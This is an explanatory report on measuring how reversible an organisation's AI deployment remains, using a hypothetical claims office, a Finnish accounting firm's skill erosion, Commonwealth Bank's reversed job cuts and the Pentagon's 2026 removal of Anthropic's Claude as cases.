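# Measuring how reversible an AI deployment remains

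## What it means to reverse an AI deployment, and what could be measured

An AI deployment is the standing use of an AI system to do part of an organisation's work, such as settling insurance claims or answering customers. Reversion means taking that work back from the system and either doing it another way or stopping it safely. The chosen alternative is the reversion target, which may be people, another supplier's AI, older software or a safe stop. Some companies have already reversed deployments. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, reports for the Associated Press that firms have rehired people after AI-linked job cuts often enough for the practice to be nicknamed the "AI boomerang", though it is hard to know how common it is.

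Reversibility matters to whole societies as well as to individual firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, that pressure weakens, and people may gradually lose influence that they cannot later regain. The paper therefore calls for measures of human influence, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of AI spending that no person supervises. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. It recommends, among other things, that organisations "benchmark reversibility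 capacity", which means assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

A measure for single organisations covers only part of reversibility. A firm may remain fully able to reverse an AI deployment and still never do so, because its competitors would undercut it. But a firm that has lost this ability can't go back even if it wants to, and a firm can test whether it still has the ability.

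### Why adoption figures will not do

Adoption figures, such as how many staff use AI and how much of the code it writes, are the easiest to collect. But the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, that wouldn't necessarily mean they had lost control of anything important, and many people would call it clearly a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues include the same problem in their open research questions, asking how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from displacement of human influence.

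Some evidence supports the objection. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which comparable students used the same AI model under two designs. Their unaided performance fell by 17% under one design and did not fall under the other, yet an adoption figure would have been the same for both groups. In theory, the same problem applies to whole populations. In the model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), populations with equal adoption and equal average skill can end up either using AI fully or returning fully to independent work.

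Minimizing the use of AI is not a sensible goal either. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence" as the aim, because some functions can go to AI with little consequence while others must stay within reach of the people who supervise the system or recover from its failures. Adoption figures still have one modest use here, which is to show how much work people would have to take over if the AI were withdrawn, but they don't show whether anyone could do it.

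### Undoing an action and reversing a deployment

Much of the technical writing on reversibility concerns something smaller than a deployment, namely whether an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) can take back a single step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a formal version. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that doing the one and then the other leaves the world as it was:

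exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action is compensable if it can't be exactly undone but another action can bring the world to an acceptable state. For example, a refund may compensate for a wrong charge. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would take too many resources.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state must exist, whoever acts must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the changed state. In their experiments on files, when someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later edits. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly warns that reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already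 gone out.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses a piece of software, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the classification. Because Anthropic had to analyse each call in isolation, the figure doesn't show whether the customers behind those calls could manage without their agents. A company may be able to reverse every edit its agent makes, yet no longer employ anyone who could do the editing. Conversely, a system that sends payments nobody can recall may be easy to retire if the people who used to send them still work there.

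An AI deployment would normally fail all of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. Staff who left cannot be restored from a backup, their return requires their consent, and customers and rivals have already acted on the change. Exact restoration is therefore the wrong standard. It is usually not what the organisation wants either, because the business has changed in the meantime, like the file that a colleague went on editing. *Revisable by Design* also treats elapsed time as a sunk cost that plays no role in rollback decisions, but elapsed time is a large part of what there is to measure when an organisation reverses a deployment.

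Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, writes that a bank's kill switch "exists only on paper" if management will not disable a failing system because critical processes would stop with it. To make the switch usable, an organisation needs a fallback, which is a way to continue work if the AI fails or is withdrawn.

### Four things to state first

The reversibility of an AI deployment is undefined until someone specifies the reversion target, the quality and volume of work required, and the time allowed. The deployment is reversible relative to that specification if the organisation can switch the work to that target and reach the required quality and volume within the time allowed. The same deployment can therefore be reversible under one specification but not under another.

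Existing definitions only partly specify what reversal requires. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires that people be able to take back any delegated task "without friction or stigma", because organisations under pressure tend to keep increasing delegation. It does not specify how much work people must be able to take back or how quickly, so a manager could declare the requirement met on almost any evidence. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, addresses both. Its definition, as given in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Business continuity* entry, refers to continuing delivery "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity".

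British financial regulators go further and require firms to commit to a limit on disruption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) glossary defines an *impact tolerance* as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in length of time and any other relevant metrics. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also applies the requirement to insurers, with policyholder protection among the things at stake. An insurer in Britain may therefore already have a figure for how long a service can be disrupted. However, these rules concern disruption, which is normally temporary. Staff can sustain a fallback for a week by working overtime and postponing leave, but not for a year.

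### The four candidate measures

*Time and cost to revert* is the most direct candidate measure. Time to revert runs from the decision to withdraw the AI system until the work again meets the stated standard and volume. Cost to revert is everything the organisation spends or loses because of the reversion, including output lost during it. The organisation can observe these only when a reversal takes place, and must rely on estimates in other years.

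Financial firms in the European Union already file something close to such estimates in their register of IT suppliers. For each function, they report a recovery time objective in hours, whether an exit plan exists, and whether taking the service back in-house would be easy, difficult or highly complex, according to the instructions on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of law. Each firm rates itself using its own definition of "easy", so the same rating can describe quite different situations. A firm that has not defined a recovery time must enter 0, while one that aims to recover in under an hour must enter 1, so sorting the register from fastest to slowest would put functions with no objective first.

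*The share of work staff can do unaided* is measured by taking the AI away and seeing what people get done. The test measures current performance, which can only help predict what would happen in a reversal. Staff who manage for an afternoon may not manage for six months, and the people tested may have left by the time the AI is withdrawn. "Share" can also mean either a share of the types of task or a share of the volume of work, and the two can differ widely.

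*Retained documents and know-how* covers manuals, old procedures and software, as well as tacit knowledge, which people have from practice and which documents do not fully capture. An auditor can establish that a manual exists but can only predict whether it would work. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman tell bank boards that continuity plans with manual reviews and fallback queues look robust on paper, but ask whether today's staff could operate them at scale with the skills they now have.

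*Switching costs* are what a user must pay or give up to leave one supplier for another, beyond the new supplier's price. An evaluator can measure them after a switch but only predict them beforehand. Either way, they cover only the move to a different supplier and are not evidence about how hard it would be to give the work back to people.

### A claims office

A hypothetical insurer once had fifty claims clerks, who each handled 20 claims a day, or 1,000 in all. It then brought in an AI system and let forty of them go. Today the remaining ten clerks and the system handle 3,000 claims a day. If the system suddenly became unavailable, the ten clerks could still do every type of task in the office, assuming they had kept their full skill. But they could handle only 200 claims a day, which is under 7% of the present volume and a fifth of the old one.

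The office's recovery time depends on hiring. Suppose it can take on 20 clerks at the start of each month, and each trains for three months before handling the usual 20 claims a day. A return to 1,000 claims a day takes 40 new clerks and four months. A return to 3,000 takes 140 new clerks and nine months. If 3,000 claims keep arriving on each of 20 working days a month, the office will have a backlog of 336,000 claims by the end of the nine months, or 112 days' work at full capacity. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the ten experienced clerks keep up their own output while somebody trains the new ones.

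| Measure | Score for the office | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost to revert, to people | 4 months for 1,000 claims a day; 9 months for 3,000, with 420 clerk-months of training pay and the backlog | Predicted, until the office has done it |
| Share of work staff can do unaided | 100% of task types; 6.7% of volume | Test result observed; reversal predicted |
| Retained documents and know-how | Full marks, if the old manuals are on file beside ten experts | Existence observed; usefulness predicted |
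| Switching cost | Low, if a rival system can take over the same files | Predicted, until the office has switched |

An inspector who counted task types, checked the filing cabinet and asked about rival suppliers would rate this office highly. The skill test is the most misleading of these checks. Its result is accurate, since the clerks can do every type of task, but it doesn't measure how much work they can handle. If the insurer cut their number from ten to five, the score would still be 100%. Only a count of volume, or an estimate of the time needed to revert, shows that the office no longer has enough capacity, even though its clerks still have the skill.

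The low switching cost is worth more than that comparison suggests if the reversion target is another AI supplier and only the first supplier has the problem. It would be worth nothing if a regulator barred all such systems, or if the rival product ran on the same underlying model and shared its fault.

Time to revert is the best measure here, but its figures rest on assumptions about hiring that the office has never tested. If training takes six months instead of three, the estimate rises from nine months to twelve. The cost figure also depends on the end date chosen for the count, because the 140 extra salaries continue after the volume is back.

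The example so far has held quality fixed, but quality can change. On the day of a drill, the ten clerks could skip half their checks and process 400 claims, which would double the office's score for volume. This is called gaming, which means improving a measured score without improving what it is meant to measure. Gaming ranges from choosing a convenient test day to outright cheating, and an organisation that reports its own results for years has many opportunities to do it.

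## Returning automated work to staff: an accounting firm and a bank call centre

The claims office's recovery times are based on invented figures for hiring and training. Real figures are scarce, partly because firms are reluctant to show outsiders that their staff have lost a skill. The fullest account is of an accounting firm that switched off a specialist program in 2015 and then found that its staff could not do the program's work properly. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) revisited it with more interviews.

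### The accounting firm

The firm, which the researchers give the pseudonym AccComp, is a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees whose services include accounting for other companies. The researchers found its problem by accident in November 2016, when they interviewed 13 people there about automation in general and three experienced accountants mentioned struggling with a task that a program used to do for them. The researchers then spoke to two managers at the program's supplier and a specialist at the national accounting association, and went back to the people most affected. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people. In the follow-up interviews they avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee brought it up.

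Only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves, and they described this from memory. Nobody measured the accountants' work before and after, as researchers in Poland later did with doctors. So the interviews are good evidence of how the loss came about, but not of how large it was.

The task was accounting for fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, which is called depreciation. Finnish rules allow a company to report different depreciation in its accounts and its tax return. If it writes off €15,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts but only €10,000 for tax, someone has to record the €5,000 difference and track it in later years. Unrecorded differences add up to a mismatch that is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this mostly by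 doing it.

Until 2008, AccComp's staff did much of this work by hand. The firm then bought a program that needed only the price of each asset and the method of depreciation. It calculated the rest, filled in a copy of the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015 senior managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted one system for everything. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

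The accountants kept producing balance sheets, but some were wrong. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and the accountants did not know the step was necessary. While the new system was being prepared, they had asked for extra features but couldn't say exactly what they needed. One accountant recalled that the project left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to record the differences. When the head of the unit later asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the old program's report.

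Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the manual work, so "forgetting" does not describe their case. A yearly test that compared each person with her own earlier score would have found no decline in them. To be useful, the test would have had to compare them with the standard the work required.

Removing the program put AccComp back in roughly its position before 2008, with a general accounting system and a lot of manual work, but this did not restore the staff's ability to do that work. An organisation can evidently restore its old procedures quite quickly and still need years to rebuild the skills they require.

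### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to two vicious circles. The program made each accountant's task easier, and its reliability made checking seem pointless. Without checking, accountants gradually lost the skill, which made the task harder to do by hand and the program more necessary. Meanwhile, the firm got good results, so its managers saw no reason to enforce training, and accountants lost the skill faster.

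The program worked very well. Errors in tax reports became rare, and so did the once-routine queries from the tax office. When a query did arrive, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer. Another stopped paying attention in training sessions about the law because the supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. If the program's reliability contributed to the loss of skill, an AI system that makes more visible mistakes might do less damage, since staff would have a reason to keep checking it.

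AccComp had safeguards. The program could display explanations of its calculations, the supplier offered training, and the firm had appointed a "key user" who attended outside courses and taught the others. An auditor using a checklist would probably have rated these measures well. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, managers encouraged outside courses without requiring them, and nobody tested what anyone knew. The key user also disliked the decision to drop the program and left over it soon afterwards. Anyone estimating the time to revert in 2014 would have assumed this person would be there to help.

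Because skill is hard to measure directly, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs instead: whether staff still know what the system is doing, whether they keep their own knowledge current, and whether they check the output. A firm could easily ask about these every year, and honest answers at AccComp would have revealed the problem. However, staff who report on their own diligence can easily exaggerate it. The study also does not test whether these signs predict how well people work after the system is removed.

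### Two years of relearning

Clients and the tax agency raised the alarm, but it is unclear how long that took. The 2023 paper puts it at some months after the switch. In the 2018 paper, one accountant remembered noticing only after a year, while Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that the allocations had been missing for two years.

AccComp called in consultants from the old program's supplier, who traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports. A client had asked how it could trust the firm's figures, and one accountant believed the firm would have faced sanctions without the consultants' help. Meanwhile the staff taught themselves by reading the program's manual and the tax rules, asking colleagues in other departments, and studying old client records in the program to work out its logic. The firm ran workshops on sample cases, had its accountants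 write manuals, and sent them to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory.

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving. But the study gives no date on which the work again met the required standard, so the full time to revert is unknown even in this unusually well-documented case.

The recovery also relied on the old program, which the firm could still open, and on its supplier, which still sold advice. An organisation that loses access to an AI model on somebody else's servers may have neither the model nor a supplier to advise it. Even with both, it could not copy a neural network's method into a spreadsheet.

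AccComp may still have been right to let the skill lapse. The program saved its accountants a great deal of time for years, and the accounting manager said that manual work on fixed assets nearly used up the firm's thin margins. Perhaps two hard years of relearning cost less than constant practice would have, but nobody added up the figures. The argument for keeping the skill is stronger than usual here, though, because the accountants remained legally responsible for reports they no longer understood.

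### The bank that kept its staff

Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that at the end of July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. These were half of the 90 cuts listed in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*.

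Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per job per working day. The bot's work included short tasks such as identity and balance checks, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*.

The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It did not say how large the rise was. A rise is compatible with the bot taking 2,000 calls a week away from staff, if customers made more than 2,000 extra calls a week for other reasons. For reversibility, the total number of calls matters more than the number the bot takes, because staff would have to handle all of them if the bot were removed.

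The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank withdrew the cuts on 21 August (*Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*, Cootamundra Herald). It said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine). According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their current job, moving to another job in the bank, and leaving with a payment.

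The bank cancelled its plan to cut the 45 jobs after about three weeks, before the staff had left. Its statement was about those jobs, and nothing in it indicates that the bank took any work back from the AI.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is closer to a real reversion. Information Age reports that it rehired some of the customer service staff it had replaced with chatbots, so unlike Commonwealth Bank, it had to find people again. The report gives no dates or numbers, and it is unclear whether people took back most of the work or only the part that the chatbots did badly.

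After its 2025 reversal, Commonwealth Bank went on to replace hundreds of offshore roles with AI, Bloomberg reported in July 2026. Many of the workers were contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg, according to the summary in Capital Brief's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*. The bank said it had hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres since the start of the year (People Matters, 2026). By September the union counted more than 1,000 job cuts for the year, many in technology and not all attributed to AI. The bank replied that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). In November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the four largest banks to hearings where it was expected to question them about such cuts (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry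 over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

The bank would probably find these later changes harder to undo. Capital Brief reports that about 85% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended within the messaging channel, and People Matters reports that AI handled nearly nine in ten without human help. If people handle the rest, withdrawing the system would leave them with roughly seven to ten times as many conversations. The bank also can't simply tell the workers near Johannesburg that they may stay, because another company employed them and the work has already gone.

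### The parts of time and cost

These cases suggest five stages in a reversal: noticing a problem, deciding what to do, hiring or recalling people, retraining them, and clearing the backlog. Time to revert starts with the decision to withdraw the system, but an organisation can notice the problem before or after that decision. Commonwealth Bank acknowledged the lasting rise in calls and then changed its plan. AccComp's managers dropped the program for unrelated reasons and learned afterwards that the fallback, manual work by their own accountants, was failing. A delay in noticing after the decision, as at AccComp, counts towards time to revert. An organisation should record any delay before the decision separately, since customers may be suffering during it too.

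| Stage | AccComp, from 2015 | Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Some months to two years, after the switch | Before the reversal; exact time unknown | Wrong accounts; overtime |
| Deciding | Unknown | About three weeks from announcing the cuts | Management time; a tribunal dispute |
| Hiring or recalling | Consultants filled the gap | Not needed | Consultants' fees; recruitment |
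| Retraining | Still going on in mid-2017 | Not needed | Courses; hours away from other work |
| Clearing the backlog | Up to two years of missing entries; duration unknown | Unknown | Fees, overtime, lost trust |

The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total. AccComp's accountants, for example, were learning the work while doing it. The biggest gap in the table is the time taken by hiring, which accounts for much of the delay in the claims office. The AccComp and bank cases include no figure for it. Klarna did hire staff, but there are no published dates to show how long that took.

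Some costs do not belong to any stage. One AccComp accountant had mainly done basic accounting, but after the switch she spent most of her time on fixed assets. Much of that time is an ongoing cost of doing the work by hand, and it should be listed as a yearly amount next to the cost to revert.

The backlog needs its own calculation. If *B* is the number of waiting cases, *c* the number that staff can handle per day and *d* the number that arrive per day, then

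days to clear the backlog = *B* / (*c* − *d*), provided that *c* is greater than *d*

Once back at full volume, the claims office would only keep pace with new claims, so its backlog of 336,000 would not shrink. To clear the backlog within a year of 240 working days, the office would need to handle another 1,400 claims a day, which would take 70 more trained clerks. An estimate that covers only the return to full daily volume omits the backlog and the staff needed to clear it.

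### How the figures can mislead

If AccComp had defined success as the number of reports delivered, its time to revert would have been close to zero. The accountants kept producing balance sheets after the switch, and only outsiders found the errors. Someone other than the team doing the work should therefore check the quality of the work.

Commonwealth Bank's three-week reversal shows only that a bank can cancel job cuts before people leave. It could mislead a board if a manager cited it as proof that AI job cuts are quick to reverse. If the bank's managers had admitted their mistake six months later, they would have had to recall people who had found other jobs or train new ones, and the three weeks don't measure how long that takes.

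Published cases are also likely to be the easier ones. A company that brings people back can announce it, and a union that forces a reversal certainly will, but a company that looked into going back and found it too expensive has nothing to announce. Journalists like to report embarrassing failures, which offsets this somewhat, but the embarrassment in these stories lies in the original cuts. The researchers learned of AccComp's long struggle only because they were there asking about something else. An average reversal time taken from press reports would therefore probably be too short.

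That leaves the organisation's own estimate of how long a reversal would take, which is easy to understate. Nobody can prove a figure of "three months" wrong until a reversal happens, and by then the person who wrote it may have left. Even an honest estimate may be far too low. AccComp's managers did not know how much of the work the program was doing, and the head of the unit was surprised to find that her accountants lacked the knowledge to do it themselves.

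A small trial would have corrected them. Once a year, AccComp could have asked its accountants to prepare one client's fixed-asset figures without the program, then compared their figures with the program's. The first trial would have revealed the missing differences, unless the firm had given the job to the key user.

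## Replacing one AI supplier with another: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

The dates of AccComp's recovery are vague because nobody was timing it. When the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) removed an AI supplier in 2026, journalists and two courts followed the process, so its dates are much better known. AccComp's accountants went back to spreadsheets, whereas the Pentagon moved most of the work to other companies' AI.

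The supplier was Anthropic, whose model Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks since 2024. According to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns faster than a human analyst could. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

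### From the order to the removal

The decision to withdraw Claude dates from 27 February, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a company from defence contracts. Reported dates for the formal designation vary. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) dates the determination to 3 March and the company's receipt of the first papers to 4 March, while the Associated Press, in Fortune (2026), reports that the Pentagon announced it on 5 March.

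Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered removal within 180 days, or by 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The new memo omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Davies may have made this change because a federal court in California had blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations a week earlier.

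The end date is less certain. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean account of its story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). But several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese account (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

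The work 吳 describes, such as analysing satellite and drone images to help identify targets, sounds like Maven's. If it was, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong, but if it belonged to the remaining 10%, both accounts could be right.

The dispute was still in court after the removal. An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the court again in October, and Morse expects the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

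| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop; Hegseth allows six months | 0 | Bloomberg Government |
| 5 March | Pentagon announces the formal designation | 6 | Fortune |
| 6 March | Davies orders removal by 2 September | 7 | CBS News |
| 26 March | California court blocks one designation | 27 | Anthropic |
| 2 April | Davies restarts the clock, to 29 September | 34 | Breaking Defense |
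| 21 May | Air Force issues its own order | 83 | Breaking Defense |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies contractors | 132 | Breaking Defense |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% has moved | 195 | Vincent |
| 25 September | Appeals court upholds the other designation | 210 | Reuters |
| 5 October | BBC reports that use has ended | 220 | 정 |
| 13 October | Anthropic petitions the appeals court | 228 | Morse |

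The removal therefore took about 220 days. It ended 39 days after Hegseth's deadline but only six days after Davies's last one. If an organisation reports how late a removal was but not how long it took, it can improve its score by reissuing the order with a later deadline.

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks after Davies's April memo to issue its own version, less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice seven weeks after that, although some had heard earlier. By then 60% of the 220 days were gone, and the contractors had 54 days to finish. An estimate of time to revert that starts when engineers begin work would miss most of this delay.

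### What "removed" meant

An organisation can't remove a system completely unless it knows where the system is. In late February the Pentagon was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Michael's 90% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could be a share of systems, users or work, and the remaining 10% could contain the hardest cases.

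The Pentagon relied on contractors to report their own use of Claude. MeriTalk reports that they had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's technology, and the Air Force laboratory's contractors reported their use through an online form. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude and could certify incorrectly in good faith. None of the reports describes an outside check on these answers.

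Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. *ICYMI*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that government lawyers in the California case said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Contractors could therefore keep using Claude to write code for a system after the Pentagon had removed Claude from it, unless the Pentagon forbade this by other means.

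Davies could also exempt critical work that had no viable alternative, and these exemptions could run beyond the six months (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). Anyone checking the October statement would need a list of the exemptions and an inventory of where Claude had been running in February. An auditor could then look for later use in invoices and network logs, which are much harder to fake than a form.

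### The forecasts and the outcome

Forecasts of the switch ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because people were forecasting different tasks. The smallest task was swapping the model, which takes minutes according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* and which a source close to Palantir called "simple" in the article. The article says the rest is slower because staff must disconnect each integration separately, and the replacement must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

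Pentagon leaders predicted less disruption from replacing Claude after they ordered its removal. In February a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In mid-March Michael was "pretty confident" of finishing within six months and expected "minimal" disruption because workflows on the rival models were very similar, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). At about the same time Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

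The longest forecast was 12 to 18 months, which Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said it could take to certify a new system in place of an existing one. He was speaking to Reuters, whose report appeared in Air Force Times. The headline of Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) applied this forecast to the whole replacement and attributed it to Pentagon users.

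| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir | "Simple" | Swapping the model | No published timing |
| Sources in Defense One | Three months or longer | Regaining an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Probably right |
| Sources in Defense One | Twelve months or longer | Replacing the whole capability | Unknown |
| Hegseth | Six months | Handing all the work to other suppliers | Just over seven months |
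| Michael | Under six months, little disruption | Replacing Claude across the military | Late; disruption not measured |
| Saunders | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system | Unknown |

The three-month forecast looks right. The Pentagon was still testing rival models for its classified systems on 8 June, more than three months after the order, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The seven-month removal does not prove Saunders wrong, because switching Claude off requires no certificate, and the Pentagon may have speeded up its approvals or moved some work to already-approved systems.

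Nobody estimated what rebuilding workflows or retraining users would take, although both may take longer than removing Claude. Two people told Reuters that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of its sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

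Part of retraining is learning how the new model fails. Experienced users know which of Claude's answers need checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Such a user may work at full speed within a week and still miss more errors than before.

Time to revert runs until the work again meets a stated standard, and the Pentagon published none. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. A contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison is unfair to the replacement models, because the government's general AI platform did not let the official build agents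 or connect AI to an inbox. All three accounts are opinions. The 220 days therefore measure how long it took to stop using Claude, and the time to recover the same quality of work remains unknown.

### Users who waited for a settlement

Some users put off the switch because they expected the order to be lifted. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that it would "slow-roll" the phase-out, betting on a settlement before the six months were up. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were delaying because they were still building workflows with Claude. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

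Waiting was a reasonable bet at the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in late March people on both sides still saw a path to a deal, and cites a 4 March email in which Michael told Anthropic "we are very close here". The California court's decision that month gave users another reason to wait. Other parts of the military moved sooner. By 20 March the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven, according to its Colonel Arlon Smith in Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

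The 220 days therefore include both the time needed to make the switch and the time people spent hoping to avoid it. An organisation could separate the two by recording when each team received the order, started work and finished. Otherwise it may conclude that its systems are hard to replace when its staff delayed because they didn't believe the order would last. A drill would not reveal this kind of delay, because participants would not expect a court to cancel the order.

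### What economists count as a switching cost

The marketing paper *Consumer Switching Costs* (Burnham, Frels and Mahajan, 2003) sorts switching costs into three groups. Procedural costs are the time and effort of choosing a new supplier, setting up its product and learning to use it, and the risk that the product will disappoint. Financial costs are lost benefits and money already spent. Relational costs come from breaking ties with the people or brand the customer knows.

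Most of the costs reported at the Pentagon were procedural, including security approval, rebuilding and retraining. Some came from technical choices made years earlier. Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud networks, which make up the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud for military operations. Rival models mainly used other companies' clouds. The financial costs would include whatever Palantir charges for rebuilding Maven. Relational costs are harder to price, but one contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the ban because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

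Adding up such costs requires detailed records, and the organisation that keeps them may want the total to look small. The economist Oz Shy (2002) proposed a way round this in *A Quick-and-Easy Method for Estimating Switching Costs*, which infers the cost from prices and market shares. Suppose that supplier 1 has *n*₁ customers and charges *p*₁, while supplier 2 has *n*₂ customers and charges *p*₂. The cost of leaving supplier 1 is then

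*S*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₂ × *n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

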